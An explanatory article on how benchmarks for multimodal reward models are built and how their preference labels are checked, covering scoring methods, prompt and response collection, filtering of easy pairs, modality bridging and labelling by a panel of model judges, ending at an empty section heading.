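# Building benchmarks for multimodal reward models and checking their labels

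## What a multimodal reward model is and how a benchmark tests it

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of another AI system, standing in for human judgement or a check of correctness. Developers use the scores to train the other system or to pick the best of several answers. A multimodal reward model does this for material that combines text with images, video or audio. Researchers test how far a reward model can be trusted with a benchmark, which is a set of prompts, each with two responses and a label recording which is better. The reward model does well when its rankings match the labels. Wrong labels undermine the test because a reward model that ranks a mislabelled pair correctly is marked wrong.

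### What the scores are for

In training, reward models are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers show people a prompt with two responses and ask them to choose one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers then train a copy of the original language model, which becomes the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer, and how a training algorithm adjusts the original model so that its responses score higher. This adjustment passes any systematic error in the reward model into the trained model. For example, if longer answers score higher whatever their content, training makes answers longer.

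In best-of-N selection, a model generates N responses to one prompt, a reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model's parameters don't change, and *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, classes the method as training-free. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions that combine text, sound and pictures. MiniCPM-2.6-O, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 2, 4, 8 or 16 candidate answers, and various reward models chose among them. The gain depends on how well the reward model chooses, since one that scored at random would do no better on average than a single attempt.

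### Scores and verdicts

Some reward models output a number. To make one, developers take a trained multimodal model, remove the layer that produces words and put in its place a small "reward head" that produces one score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, train such a model on pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

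P(response 1 beats response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose they are 1.5 and 0.5. Then exp(1.5) is 4.48, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and the predicted probability that people prefer response 1 is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the response people preferred. This loss is 0.31 if they preferred response 1 and 1.31 if they preferred response 2, in which case the parameters change more. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, because the formula depends only on their difference, so a single score means little on its own.

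A model judge needs no new layer. A developer prompts a general multimodal model to compare or rate responses, and the model writes its verdict as text. R1-Reward, one of the judges in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, writes out its reasoning and then "1" or "2", while Seed-1.5-VL writes only the number. Under the same training protocol, Zhang and colleagues found the reasoning judge clearly better on coding and safety, while the plain reward head did as well or better on visual question answering, general questions and hallucination. The reward head also takes less compute to run, which matters when reinforcement learning requires many scores. Model judges are easier to obtain, though, because any vision-language model can serve as one, as Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) point out in *Multimodal RewardBench*.

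In pairwise judging, the model sees two responses and names the better one, so it can show position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because it comes first or second. In single-response judging, the model rates each response separately and the higher rating wins. Models with a reward head always work this way. Order then has no effect, but the ratings can tie, and Chan and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the better response gets a strictly higher rating. Under that rule, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny got 0.65% of pairs right, down from 40% in pairwise judging. Most of its ratings were probably equal or unreadable, because to misrank 99% of pairs it would have had to tell the better response from the worse one almost every time.

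### One pair from start to finish

A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one labeled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). One pair from Chan and colleagues' benchmark has a picture of a window sill with cups, a teapot and a candle, and a sound clip of a sliding rail. The question is "What's happening?", with four options: pulling the door, blowing out the fire, pulling the window, pouring water. The clip alone could be of a door or a window, and the picture alone doesn't show what is moving, so both are needed to reach the right answer, pulling the window.

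Eight models answered the question. One response goes through the picture step by step, finds no door or fire, and notes that the window is open. Another relies on the sound, interprets it as a door sliding open and shut, and answers "pulling the door". A panel of models rated the responses, and people then checked the ranking. The window answer was labeled as the chosen response, and the door answer as the rejected one.

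The reward model receives the picture, the clip, the question and the two responses, but not the label. If it scores the window answer 1.5 and the door answer 0.5, it ranks the pair correctly. Scores of 1.01 and 1.00 would count the same, because the size of the gap doesn't matter. Accuracy is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, and random guessing gets 50%. Some benchmarks are stricter. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) describes a second measure in MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a small set of pairs about images and video, which gives credit only if the reward model ranks every pair for a prompt correctly.

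In a second pair, the task is to match a sound clip to one of four pictured instruments. One response argues at some length for the French horn, while the other says in one line that the clip is a drum beat and picks the drums. The label marks the drums response as the better one. Qwen-Omni-7B, acting as judge, preferred the French horn response because its analysis was "more detailed". But the paper's running text describes the reverse, saying that the model mistook a brass instrument for a drum beat. If the running text were right, the label would be wrong and the judge's choice should have been counted as correct.

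### Judging answers and judging media

Multimodal reward modeling covers two jobs. In one, the reward model compares two text answers about an image, video or sound in the prompt. In the other, the responses it compares are images, videos or sounds that a model has generated. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers both with nine tasks. Four have text responses, and five have generated images, edited images, video, audio or 3D objects.

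A reward model that is good at judging answers to understanding tasks is not necessarily good at judging generated media, or vice versa. Across the reward models that Jin and colleagues tested, accuracies on text, image and video understanding were closely correlated (0.8 to 0.9), as were accuracies on image, video and 3D generation (mostly 0.7 to 0.8). Their training runs are stronger evidence. They trained one version of MiniCPM-o-2.6 only on pairs of generated images and videos, which raised its accuracy on generated images from 47% to 59% but lowered its accuracy on text answers about images from 52% to 46%. Training on text answers about images had the opposite effect on those two tasks, but it also helped a good deal with edited images and generated audio, so the two kinds of judging overlap.

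*VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for video and audio generated together, has to weigh picture quality, sound quality, fidelity to the prompt and whether the picture and sound match. Code and mathematics can often be checked automatically, but *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) notes that images are hard to verify that way.

### Correct or merely preferred

Labels also come in two kinds. A correctness label is based on a fact, such as whether a sound came from a window, regardless of what people prefer. A preference label records which response people liked better, and it can change with the people and the criterion.

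Yasunaga and colleagues separate correctness from preference for open-ended answers. Annotators first mark each response as correct or incorrect and then decide which is better. A pair tests correctness if exactly one response is correct, and preference if both are correct or both are wrong. Only 654 of the benchmark's 5,211 pairs, about one in eight, are preference pairs, so a reward model's overall accuracy mostly measures how well it spots errors.

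Even correctness needs a definition, because a response can reach the right final answer by bad reasoning. Some rejected responses in the reasoning part of Hu and colleagues' benchmark do this. A judge that looked only at the final answer could not distinguish them from correct responses with sound reasoning.

To handle preference, Jin and colleagues give the reward model a sentence stating the criterion along with the prompt and two responses, and the label applies only to that criterion. One image might be more realistic than the other but less faithful to the prompt. Annotators can also record a tie, which adds a third possible verdict and lowers the score expected from random guessing. People disagree more when the criterion is unstated. Lambert and colleagues report that disagreement between annotators caps accuracy on older preference test sets at 60 to 70%. A reward model that scores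 70% on such a set may have reached the ceiling, but on a set with sound correctness labels, the same score means it judged three in ten pairs wrongly.

### From text to video and sound

Later benchmarks followed the design of RewardBench, which came out in 2024 with 2,985 text-only pairs in its four core sections. In many pairs, the rejected response has a subtle but verifiable fault, such as a bug in a program. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses new human prompts and is harder, with models scoring about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

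Benchmarks for text answers about images followed, including VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench (MMRB1), by Yasunaga and colleagues at Meta. Video had less coverage. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) count only 25 video pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 443 in Jin and colleagues' set. Their own benchmark, VURB, has 2,100. Generated media had separate benchmarks, such as GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-RewardBench, before Hu and colleagues at Meta combined generated images, edited images, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning in MMRB2. *TuneJury* (2026), a study of music reward models, names *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) as a benchmark for them.

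*You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces MR²Bench-Image, a benchmark that starts from rankings instead of pairs. People ranked eight responses to each of 240 prompts, and each ranking implies 28 pairs.

| Benchmark | Year | Size | What the reward model judges | Who labelled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2024 | 2,985 pairs | Text answers to text | People, verifying mostly existing data | Lambert and colleagues |
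| GenAI-Bench | 2024 | 9,810 | Generated images and video, edited images | People | Jin and colleagues |
| VL-RewardBench | 2024 | 1,247 pairs | Text answers about images | GPT and people | *DT2IT-MRM*; Jin and colleagues |
| MMRB1 | 2025 | 5,211 pairs | Text answers about images | Experts; existing answer keys | Yasunaga and colleagues |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 2025 | 170 | Text answers about images and video | People | Jin and colleagues |
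| VideoGen-RewardBench | 2025 | 26,457 | Generated video | People | Jin and colleagues |
| CASIA Omni-RewardBench | 2025 | 3,725 pairs | Text answers; generated images, video, audio and 3D | Three PhD students | Jin and colleagues |
| MMRB2 | 2026 | 4,000 pairs | Generated and edited images, mixed text and images, visual reasoning | Professional annotators | Hu and colleagues |
| MR²Bench-Image | 2026 | 240 rankings of eight | Text answers about images | People | *You Only Judge Once* |
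| VURB | 2026 | 2,100 pairs | Text answers about video | Answer keys, then three people | Wei and colleagues |
| HKUST Omni-RewardBench | 2026 | 1,375 pairs | Text answers about sound and pictures together | Panel of models, then graduate researchers | Chan and colleagues |

Published benchmark sizes are sometimes inconsistent. *DT2IT-MRM* gives 4,711 released samples for MMRB1, 500 fewer than the full benchmark. The release probably leaves out the Hateful Memes subset, which has 500 samples. The category breakdown in Chan and colleagues' appendix gives a total of 1,395, but its rows add up to 1,375, the figure in the main text.

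Two benchmarks in the table share the name Omni-RewardBench: one from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) and a later one from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Every HKUST prompt combines text, sound and an image or video, and every response is text. The CASIA pairs cover nine tasks, most of which involve no sound. Papers often use the name without specifying which benchmark they mean. For example, *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) reports a test on 430 "non-tie" pairs from "Omni-RewardBench", with text responses to prompts that combine text and an image. These pairs must come from the CASIA set, since the HKUST set has no ties and its prompts always include sound.

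### The stages of construction

The HKUST benchmark took shape in four stages: collecting prompts, generating responses, labelling with models and checking by hand. Other teams order the work differently. For the generative tasks in MMRB2, model judges sift out easy pairs before people label the rest, and in VURB an answer key decides which response is correct before people check the reasoning. With the testing that follows, the usual sequence is:

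1. Collect prompts that need the modalities the benchmark claims to cover.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt, with models of differing ability.
3. Form pairs and label them, by answer key, by a panel of models, by people or by some mixture.
4. Check the labels by hand, and correct or drop the doubtful pairs.
5. Test the finished set for shortcuts, such as pairs that a judge can solve with the sound switched off.
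6. Run reward models on the set and read their accuracies against the number of pairs and the likely share of wrong labels.

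## Collecting prompts and candidate responses

Before anyone labels a pair of responses, benchmark builders decide where to get the prompts, which models will answer them, and which of the resulting pairs are worth having a person label. Each decision affects the scores that reward models later get.

### Reusing prompts and writing new ones

Existing test sets are the cheapest source of prompts. They come with images or clips, and often with an answer key that helps to decide which response is correct. Chan and colleagues took every prompt in the HKUST benchmark from four sets of questions about sound and pictures:

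- AVHBench, which tests whether models report sounds or objects that aren't there (557 pairs)
- AV-Odyssey, multiple-choice questions on 26 tasks, in areas such as music and daily life (417 pairs)
- OmniBench, questions that need the picture, the sound and the text together (281 pairs)
- WorldSense, multiple-choice questions about videos with sound (120 pairs)

The overall score depends mostly on three of the benchmark's 22 subcategories. Cross-modal hallucination, audio arts and audio-visual correspondence hold 880 of the 1,375 pairs, or 64%. Text recognition has three pairs and quantitative analysis has four, so a reward model could misjudge all seven and lose only about half a percentage point.

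The source of a prompt also affects how strongly a correct answer indicates that the model perceived the input. Some questions need only a yes or no, such as "Is the water making sound in the audio?" A model that guesses at random gets such a question right half the time, so a response can be correct even if the model didn't perceive the sound. Reusing prompts also raises licensing issues. AV-Odyssey's licence requires users to contact its creators for permission, and AVHBench states no licence terms. Together they supply 71% of the HKUST pairs.

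Hu and colleagues drew on more sources for MMRB2. They count 21, but two are new tasks and one benchmark, RealUnify, is counted under both image generation and reasoning, so the prompts come from 18 existing benchmarks plus the new tasks. They used stratified sampling, dividing the prompts by difficulty and task type and drawing from each group, which keeps a large block of easy prompts from crowding out the rest. They also gave more weight to benchmarks with broad coverage and hard prompts. Some sources still contributed very few pairs. Of the 1,000 pairs with mixed text and images, 421 come from ISG-Bench and 28 from MMMG, too few to give a reliable separate score for MMMG.

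Hu and colleagues took prompts only from test splits, the parts of datasets reserved for evaluation. Developers often train on the other parts, and a reward model that had trained on a prompt would have an unfair advantage. Using test splits reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they are usually public too. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to limit the same risk in *VL-RewardBench* by taking their reasoning prompts from two recent question sets, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse. They used only the versions of MathVerse questions that rely heavily on the figure, so that a judge would need to look at it.

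New prompts can fill gaps in existing sets. Hu and colleagues found little on editing text within images or combining several images, so they created a task for each. For text editing, they collected 200 real pictures of objects, generated 500 more, inspected all of them by hand and had GPT-4o write the editing instructions. For multi-image editing, AI agents wrote instructions for two or three input images and generated some of the images. The two tasks account for 292 of the 1,000 editing pairs. The multi-image pairs were much harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge overall, agreed with people on 69% of them, compared with 85% of the text-editing pairs.

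GPT-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made the 500 synthetic pictures in the prompts and also produced candidate edits for the benchmark. They may be better at editing pictures of the kind they generate, which would affect which responses win. Hu and colleagues report no test of this. A simple test would be to compare the two models' win rates on real and synthetic pictures.

Academic test sets and synthetic prompts may not resemble what users ask. For VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues included 6,484 English samples from WildVision, which collects questions and preferences from people using online demos. Their later selection left only 183 general-instruction pairs among the benchmark's 1,250 (later papers count 1,247). Of the rest, 749 test for hallucinated image content and 318 test reasoning. Hu and colleagues say future versions of MMRB2 could add everyday user queries and other languages,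 which it lacks.

### Choosing the models that respond

A reward model has to choose between the outputs of whatever system it is helping to train, so a benchmark built from the outputs of older or weaker models can misrepresent how well it will do that. On MMRB2's image-generation pairs, ImageReward, a reward model from 2023, was right 54% of the time. HPSv3, from 2025, reached 60%, and the model judge Qwen3-VL-32B reached 64%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the older reward models were trained on images from earlier generators and did not transfer well to images from current ones. This is plausible, but HPSv3 also uses a much more capable base model than ImageReward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training images.

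The pool should also include stronger and weaker models, but not so far apart that the winner is predictable. MMRB2 uses 23 models and agents. In image generation, people preferred GPT-Image-1 in 60% of its comparisons and FLUX, the weakest of eight models, in 37% (counting ties as half). Because even the weakest model often wins, a reward model can't get a high score only by recognising which model made the image. Pairing responses from the same generator removes that shortcut completely (see the section on shortcuts).

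Some prompts are so hard that the available models fail in uninteresting ways. For example, when asked for a sequence of text and images, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image often produced the wrong number of images. If most responses failed like this, many pairs would test little more than the ability to count images. Hu and colleagues therefore built agents in which a language model plans the answer, calls separate tools to generate or edit images, and sees the results before continuing, for up to 15 turns. The agents' performance depended heavily on the image tool. The agent with Gemini's image model won 57% of its comparisons, while the one with FLUX won 40%.

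The HKUST pool is smaller and less varied, with eight open models of between 3 and 78 billion parameters. Six belong to the Qwen family and two to InternVL, whose next version is built on Qwen language models. Related models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and if all eight misidentify a sound, the question has no correct response to put in a pair. A panel of judges then ranks the responses, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of those the panel broadly agrees on form the pair. The two responses therefore differ widely in quality, which makes the pairs fairly easy to judge.

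Length can also reveal which response is better. For their reasoning pairs, Li and colleagues generated answers with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and paired two answers only if their word counts differed by less than 10% of the shorter one. This left 1,204 candidate pairs. GPT-4o drafted a label for each, and people checked the drafts and kept 318 pairs. GPT-4o later scored highest of the 16 judges on this part of the benchmark, with 71% against 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It may be the better judge of reasoning, but it had also written many of the answers and drafted all of the labels. Using a model outside the leaderboard to draft the labels would have avoided this ambiguity.

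### Natural and inserted errors

The errors in rejected responses can be natural, meaning that a model made them while answering, or inserted on purpose. POVID, one of the sources for VL-RewardBench, makes its rejected responses by adding false details to good descriptions of images.

Inserting an error into a response lets the builder choose the type of error, know from the start which response is worse, and keep the two responses otherwise alike. But a judge may be able to detect the edit from the text alone. If someone inserts a surfboard into the description of a kitchen, a judge can reject the description as implausible without looking at the picture. Running the judge without the picture shows whether this is happening. The builder also decides how common each type of error is, and those frequencies may not match how often models make such errors in practice.

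Natural errors are more realistic but harder to label. In one MMRB2 pair, both images came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and one showed too few people. In another, FLUX generated something other than the railway underpass specified in the prompt. A response can contain several errors, both responses can be wrong, or a response with a factual error can be better in other ways. People have to judge these pairs, and many are discarded.

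Li and colleagues' main results don't show whether reward models that catch inserted errors also catch natural ones, because they combine the POVID pairs with pairs from two other sources, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, in a single hallucination score. Separate scores for each source would help answer this. Without them, a high score on inserted errors is weak evidence that a model catches natural ones.

Builders can also collect natural errors and select them by type, which gives some of the control that inserting errors offers. For MMRB2's reasoning task, annotators checked each response separately before Hu and colleagues formed the pairs. In 676 of the 1,000 pairs, the rejected response has a wrong answer. In the other 324, it has the right answer, but all three annotators found major errors in the reasoning.

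### Modality bridging

Few models could take in text, sound and pictures together when Chan and colleagues built their benchmark. They therefore used modality bridging, in which one model describes the sound or the picture in words so that another model, which can't process it directly, can still answer. For a question with a picture and a sound clip, it works like this:

1. Two omni-modal models, Qwen-Omni-3B and Qwen-Omni-7B, receive the question, the picture and the clip directly.
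2. Four vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 72B) and InternVL2.5 (4B and 78B), can't process sound. An audio-language model first writes a caption for the clip, and they receive the question, the picture and the caption.
3. Two audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct and Qwen-Audio-Chat, can't process pictures. A vision-language model describes the picture, and they receive the question, the clip and the description.
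4. All eight models reason step by step and choose an answer.

Six of the eight responses therefore depend on somebody else's description. In the window example from the previous section, the caption was "Sound of sliding rail being pulled". This is a good caption because it doesn't specify a door or a window, which has to be determined from the picture.

A poor caption can make the right answer impossible to find. In the instrument pair from the previous section, the response labeled as better answers drums. The rejected response refers to "the description of the audio as a continuous musical piece" and picks the French horn because brass instruments can sustain notes. Chan and colleagues don't name the model that wrote this, but the wording suggests it was working from a caption that didn't mention drums. If so, the French horn was a reasonable inference from the caption, and the caption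 caused the error.

Captions can also lead to bad reasoning when the answer is right. Another question asks what happens after a man catches a fish. The audio caption appears to describe music and the sound of a person "attempting to stand on a log". The chosen response correctly says that the man releases the fish, which the video shows. It then rules out the other options because the "audio transcript" doesn't mention them, although the caption doesn't mention releasing the fish either. No model with direct access to the sound would have referred to a transcript.

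Errors of this kind make a pair harder for some judges than for others. A judge that processes sound can check the French horn answer against the clip, though it may still get the pair wrong, as Qwen-Omni-7B did. A judge that relies on the same poor caption can't, and may accept the French horn answer, so its result depends more on the caption than on its own ability.

Chan and colleagues measured how much caption quality matters when bridged models act as judges. They replaced captions from Qwen2-Audio-Instruct with captions from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For audio-language judges, they replaced picture descriptions from a small Qwen model with descriptions from GPT-4o. They describe the improvement as consistent, though average pairwise accuracy rose for 13 of 16 judges and fell for three, with a mean gain of about 1.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained most, rising from 67.4% to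 71.7%. The experiment covers only judges, but the models that wrote the responses depend on captions in the same way, so better captions would probably have removed some errors from the responses too.

The basic control is to store each caption with the response that depended on it. When a bridged response is rejected, a checker can then compare the caption with the original clip or picture and set the pair aside if the caption caused the error. Builders could also report separate scores for pairs where both responses come from models with direct access to every input. If bridged judges do much worse than omni-modal judges only on the other pairs, captions are the likely cause.

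### Filtering out easy pairs

Most pairs collected this way are so easy that they don't reveal differences between good judges. When Li and colleagues sampled pairs at random from the same kinds of task as VL-RewardBench, Gemini models got more than 95% right. Ensemble filtering removes pairs on which a group of model judges agree, so people can spend their time on the harder ones.

Hu and colleagues filtered the response pairs in MMRB2's three generative tasks using nine judges: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each judge compared the two responses in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. They dropped a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or more) favoured the same response.

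The rule is cautious about dropping pairs. If one judge disagrees with the other eight in both orders, the split is 16 to 2, and the pair stays. Position bias can also keep a pair in the set. A judge that always picks the first response gives one verdict to each side, so two such judges produce the same 16 to 2 split even when the other seven agree in both orders.

Weak judges make the filter remove even fewer pairs. Suppose that seven judges agree in both orders and two choose at random. The filter drops the pair only if at most one of the four random verdicts goes against the majority, which happens about 31% of the time. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both score about 51% on the finished benchmark, close to random. They probably did better on the raw pairs, because the filter removed pairs that were easy for them.

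Nobody has labelled the pairs at this stage, so the filter measures agreement, not correctness. It also drops pairs that nearly all the judges get wrong, which would be some of the most useful in a benchmark because they would reveal errors that many judges share. Labelling a sample of the dropped pairs by hand would show how many of these there are. Hu and colleagues don't report doing this, or how many pairs the filter dropped.

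Li and colleagues filtered datasets that already had preference labels, keeping a pair only if four small judges all disagreed with its label. The judges were LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each judge compared every pair three times with the order randomised, and the majority of the three counted as its verdict. Li and colleagues reasoned that an error shared by several small models is likely to reflect a general difficulty, which larger models might share. The filter left 3,785 pairs.

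A filter that keeps only the pairs where all four judges disagree with the label can't distinguish hard pairs from mislabelled ones. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 pairs are mislabelled, and that the four judges unanimously pick the truly better response in 60% of pairs and the truly worse one in 5%. The filter keeps 475 of the 9,500 correctly labelled pairs and 300 of the 500 mislabelled ones, which raises the label error rate from 5% to 39%.

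People therefore have to check the pairs that pass a filter like this. Li and colleagues discarded pairs if the label was wrong, both responses were incorrect, the responses differed only in style, or the image quality was too poor. They kept 932 of the 3,785 pairs, about one in four. They estimated that each pair takes 65 seconds to check, so checking all 3,785 once would take about 68 hours.

### Whether filtering is unfair to the judges that did it

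A judge used to choose the pairs may be at a disadvantage when it is later tested on them. This is partly by design in VL-RewardBench, where the filter kept only pairs that Qwen2-VL-7B had misjudged. When Li and colleagues tested the model again, it got 32% of the general pairs and 19% of the hallucination pairs right, well below chance. It scored above zero because its verdicts vary between runs. On the reasoning pairs, which had not gone through the filter, it scored 51%.

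Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the objection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 language models and four text-only tasks. They took one model at a time and trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples. They removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right, repeated the process, and tested all 18 models on the remaining examples. Accuracy fell for nearly all of them. On one task, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model none scored above 45%. No model rose in the ranking when the filter was based on it, and almost all dropped several places, except the weakest models, which had little room to fall.

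This effect is hard to separate from ordinary difficulty in VL-RewardBench. Qwen2-VL-7B has the lowest hallucination score of all 16 judges, but it also comes last on the unfiltered reasoning pairs. The larger Qwen2-VL-72B is 4 points behind Llama-3.2-90B on reasoning and 25 points behind on hallucination, which suggests that the filter may lower scores for a whole model family. Yet Phi-3.5-Vision and Pixtral-12B, which have no obvious relation to the filter's judges, also score only 22% and 26% on hallucination. The filtered pairs are clearly hard for many models, but these results don't establish whether the filter lowered scores more for the Qwen and LLaVA families than for others.

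Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could introduce bias, but argue that nine varied judges and a 90% threshold limit the filter to near-trivial pairs and prevent any one model from having much influence. The disadvantage to judges in the filter is small if the dropped pairs really are trivial for every judge. Suppose that two equally good judges each get 800 of 1,000 raw pairs right, and that only one of them is in the filter. The filter drops 400 pairs, all of which that judge got right, leaving it with 400 correct out of 600, or 67%. If the other judge got 20 of the dropped pairs wrong, it has 420 correct, or 70%. If it got only four wrong, the difference is less than one point. Dropping pairs that the whole filter got wrong instead helps the judges in the filter.

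The published scores show no sign of a large penalty for models used in the filter. The filter used GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 trails Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 2.3 points on the three filtered tasks and by 9.3 points on the reasoning task, for which Hu and colleagues describe no such filter. A strong penalty should have made the gap wider on the filtered tasks, although the tasks differ so much that this is weak evidence. All nine judges also score far above the 19% that Qwen2-VL-7B got in VL-RewardBench. The claim about variety is less convincing, since eight of the nine judges come from OpenAI or Google.

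Hu and colleagues could check for a penalty by removing one judge from the filter, applying the 90% rule to the remaining 16 verdicts, and seeing whether that judge moves up in the ranking. They would need no new labels, because the remaining eight judges would drop every pair that the nine dropped, and people have already labelled the rest.

Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a varied group of judges might be less unfair to any one model, but they did not test this. They also found that filters based on stronger models left more examples on which human annotators disagreed, and they expect the same from a group of models. Some of those examples may be difficult, while others are ambiguous or mislabelled, and benchmark builders can't tell them apart by checking whether models agree.

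## Labelling response pairs with a panel of models

Chan and colleagues had eight models rate each of the eight responses to every question in the HKUST benchmark. That makes 64 ratings per question, or 88,000 if each of the 1,375 pairs comes from a different question. Paying people for that many ratings would be expensive, so a labelling panel does the first round. Several models score the responses, and an algorithm combines their scores into one label.

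### What the evaluators see and score

Chan and colleagues use a panel of eight models, which they call evaluators. Qwen-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o-2.6 can process text, sound and pictures together. Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct and Kimi-Audio-7B are audio-language models. The other four are vision-language models: InternVL3-78B, LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-72B, Gemma-3-27B and a model the paper calls Qwen2.5-72B, which is probably the vision version, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. An evaluator that can't process the sound or the picture gets a written description of it, a technique called modality bridging.

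Each evaluator sees one response at a time, along with the question, the sound and picture, and the correct answer from the source dataset. The prompt instructs it to compare the response with the correct answer and then rate five qualities from 1 to 5: integration (how well the response combines the sound, picture and text), relevance, completeness, clarity and consistency. Finally, the evaluator gives an overall score, also from 1 to 5, which should reflect the match with the correct answer, the five ratings and the response's general usefulness. The ranking apparently uses only this overall score.

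Correctness isn't one of the five qualities, and the prompt doesn't specify how much it should count. One evaluator could give a clear, well-organised wrong answer a 3 while another gives it a 1, and both would be following the instructions.

### From scores to a pair

The algorithm turns the scores into a preference pair in five steps:

1. For each evaluator, sort the responses by score, so that the best has rank 1.
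2. Give each response n − rank points from that evaluator, where n is the number of responses. With eight responses, first place earns seven points and last place none. A response's total over all evaluators is its Borda count.
3. Calculate the variance of each response's scores, which is the average squared distance from their mean.
4. Drop every response whose variance is above a threshold.
5. Sort the remaining responses by Borda count. The top one becomes the chosen response and the bottom one the rejected response. If fewer than two remain, the question yields no pair.

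Here is a small example with four responses, three evaluators and a threshold of 1:

| Response | Scores | Points | Borda count | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 5, 4, 5 | 3 + 2 + 3 | 8 | 0.22 | Chosen |
| r2 | 4, 5, 1 | 2 + 3 + 0 | 5 | 2.89 | Dropped |
| r3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3 | 0.67 | Not used |
| r4 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 | 0.22 | Rejected |

The first two evaluators gave r2 high scores, but the third gave it the lowest score. Its mean score is 3.33, and the squared distances from the mean (0.44, 2.78 and 5.44) average 2.89. Since this is above 1, r2 drops out, although it has the second-highest Borda count. Of the other three, r1 has the most Borda points and r4 the fewest.

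Chan and colleagues don't give the threshold they used. Their diagram of the window question shows three responses, with variances of 1.1, 1.5 and 2.5, and only the last is above the threshold. The window and door answers form the pair, so the excluded response must be "D. Pouring water". It was wrong, and the evaluators were given the correct answer, but they still disagreed about how low to score it.

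### Why the correct answer helps weak judges

An evaluator that is given the correct answer mainly has to compare two short pieces of text, instead of solving the question first to tell which responses are right. Even a model that can't process sound could make this comparison. For example, one evaluator begins its explanation for "D. Pouring water" by noting that the correct answer is "Pulling the window".

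At least five of the eight evaluators also appear in the benchmark's rankings, where they judge the pairs without seeing the correct answer. In pairwise judging, Kimi-Audio gets 55% right, Qwen2-Audio-7B 66%, MiniCPM 71%, Qwen-Omni-7B 74% and InternVL3-78B 79%. Single-response judging is closer to the panel's task, because its prompt uses the same five qualities and scale. Qwen2-Audio-7B gives the better response a strictly higher score in only 26% of pairs, and Qwen-Omni-7B in 55%. Many of the remaining pairs are probably ties. Chan and colleagues don't report how accurate each evaluator was when it had the correct answer, so how much it helped is unknown, but these models would have been a poor panel without it.

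Giving a judge the correct answer should also make it much less likely to reward mistakes that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for marking the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own provider.

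### Where the correct answer does not help

If two responses reach the same answer, comparing them with the key can't show which is better. The ranking then depends on clarity, completeness and whatever else the evaluators prefer. The algorithm sets no minimum gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it will produce a pair even if all eight are correct. The key also can't reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer, as in the fishing question from the previous section.

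A wrong answer key is worse, because it misleads all eight evaluators at once. They agree, the variance stays low, and the pair passes the filter. Adding evaluators wouldn't help, since they would get the same key. Some keys are also open to dispute. One question asks whether a sound clip matches a video. The clip has ocean waves and a woman speaking, while the video shows a man and a puppy playing in the water at a beach. The label favours "yes", on the grounds that the woman is presumably off camera, since the video is filmed from a third-person perspective. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the response that said "no" and lost the point, though a careful person might have made the same choice.

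Builders can limit which judgements the reference answer influences. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) paired answers to legal questions, where each answer had to rely on a set of retrieved passages. Their main labeller, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, used the reference answer only to judge correctness and completeness. It judged faithfulness by checking whether the passages supported each answer.

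A fixed rule then compared the responses. If the passages contained the answer, an attempt to answer beat a refusal. The rule compared two attempts on faithfulness, then correctness, then completeness, and the first difference decided the pair. Franzone and colleagues discarded pairs with no difference, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. Each pair records which quality decided it, so a user can separate errors of fact from missing details. The HKUST panel's overall score combines these qualities in whatever way each evaluator chooses.

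### Differences in scale

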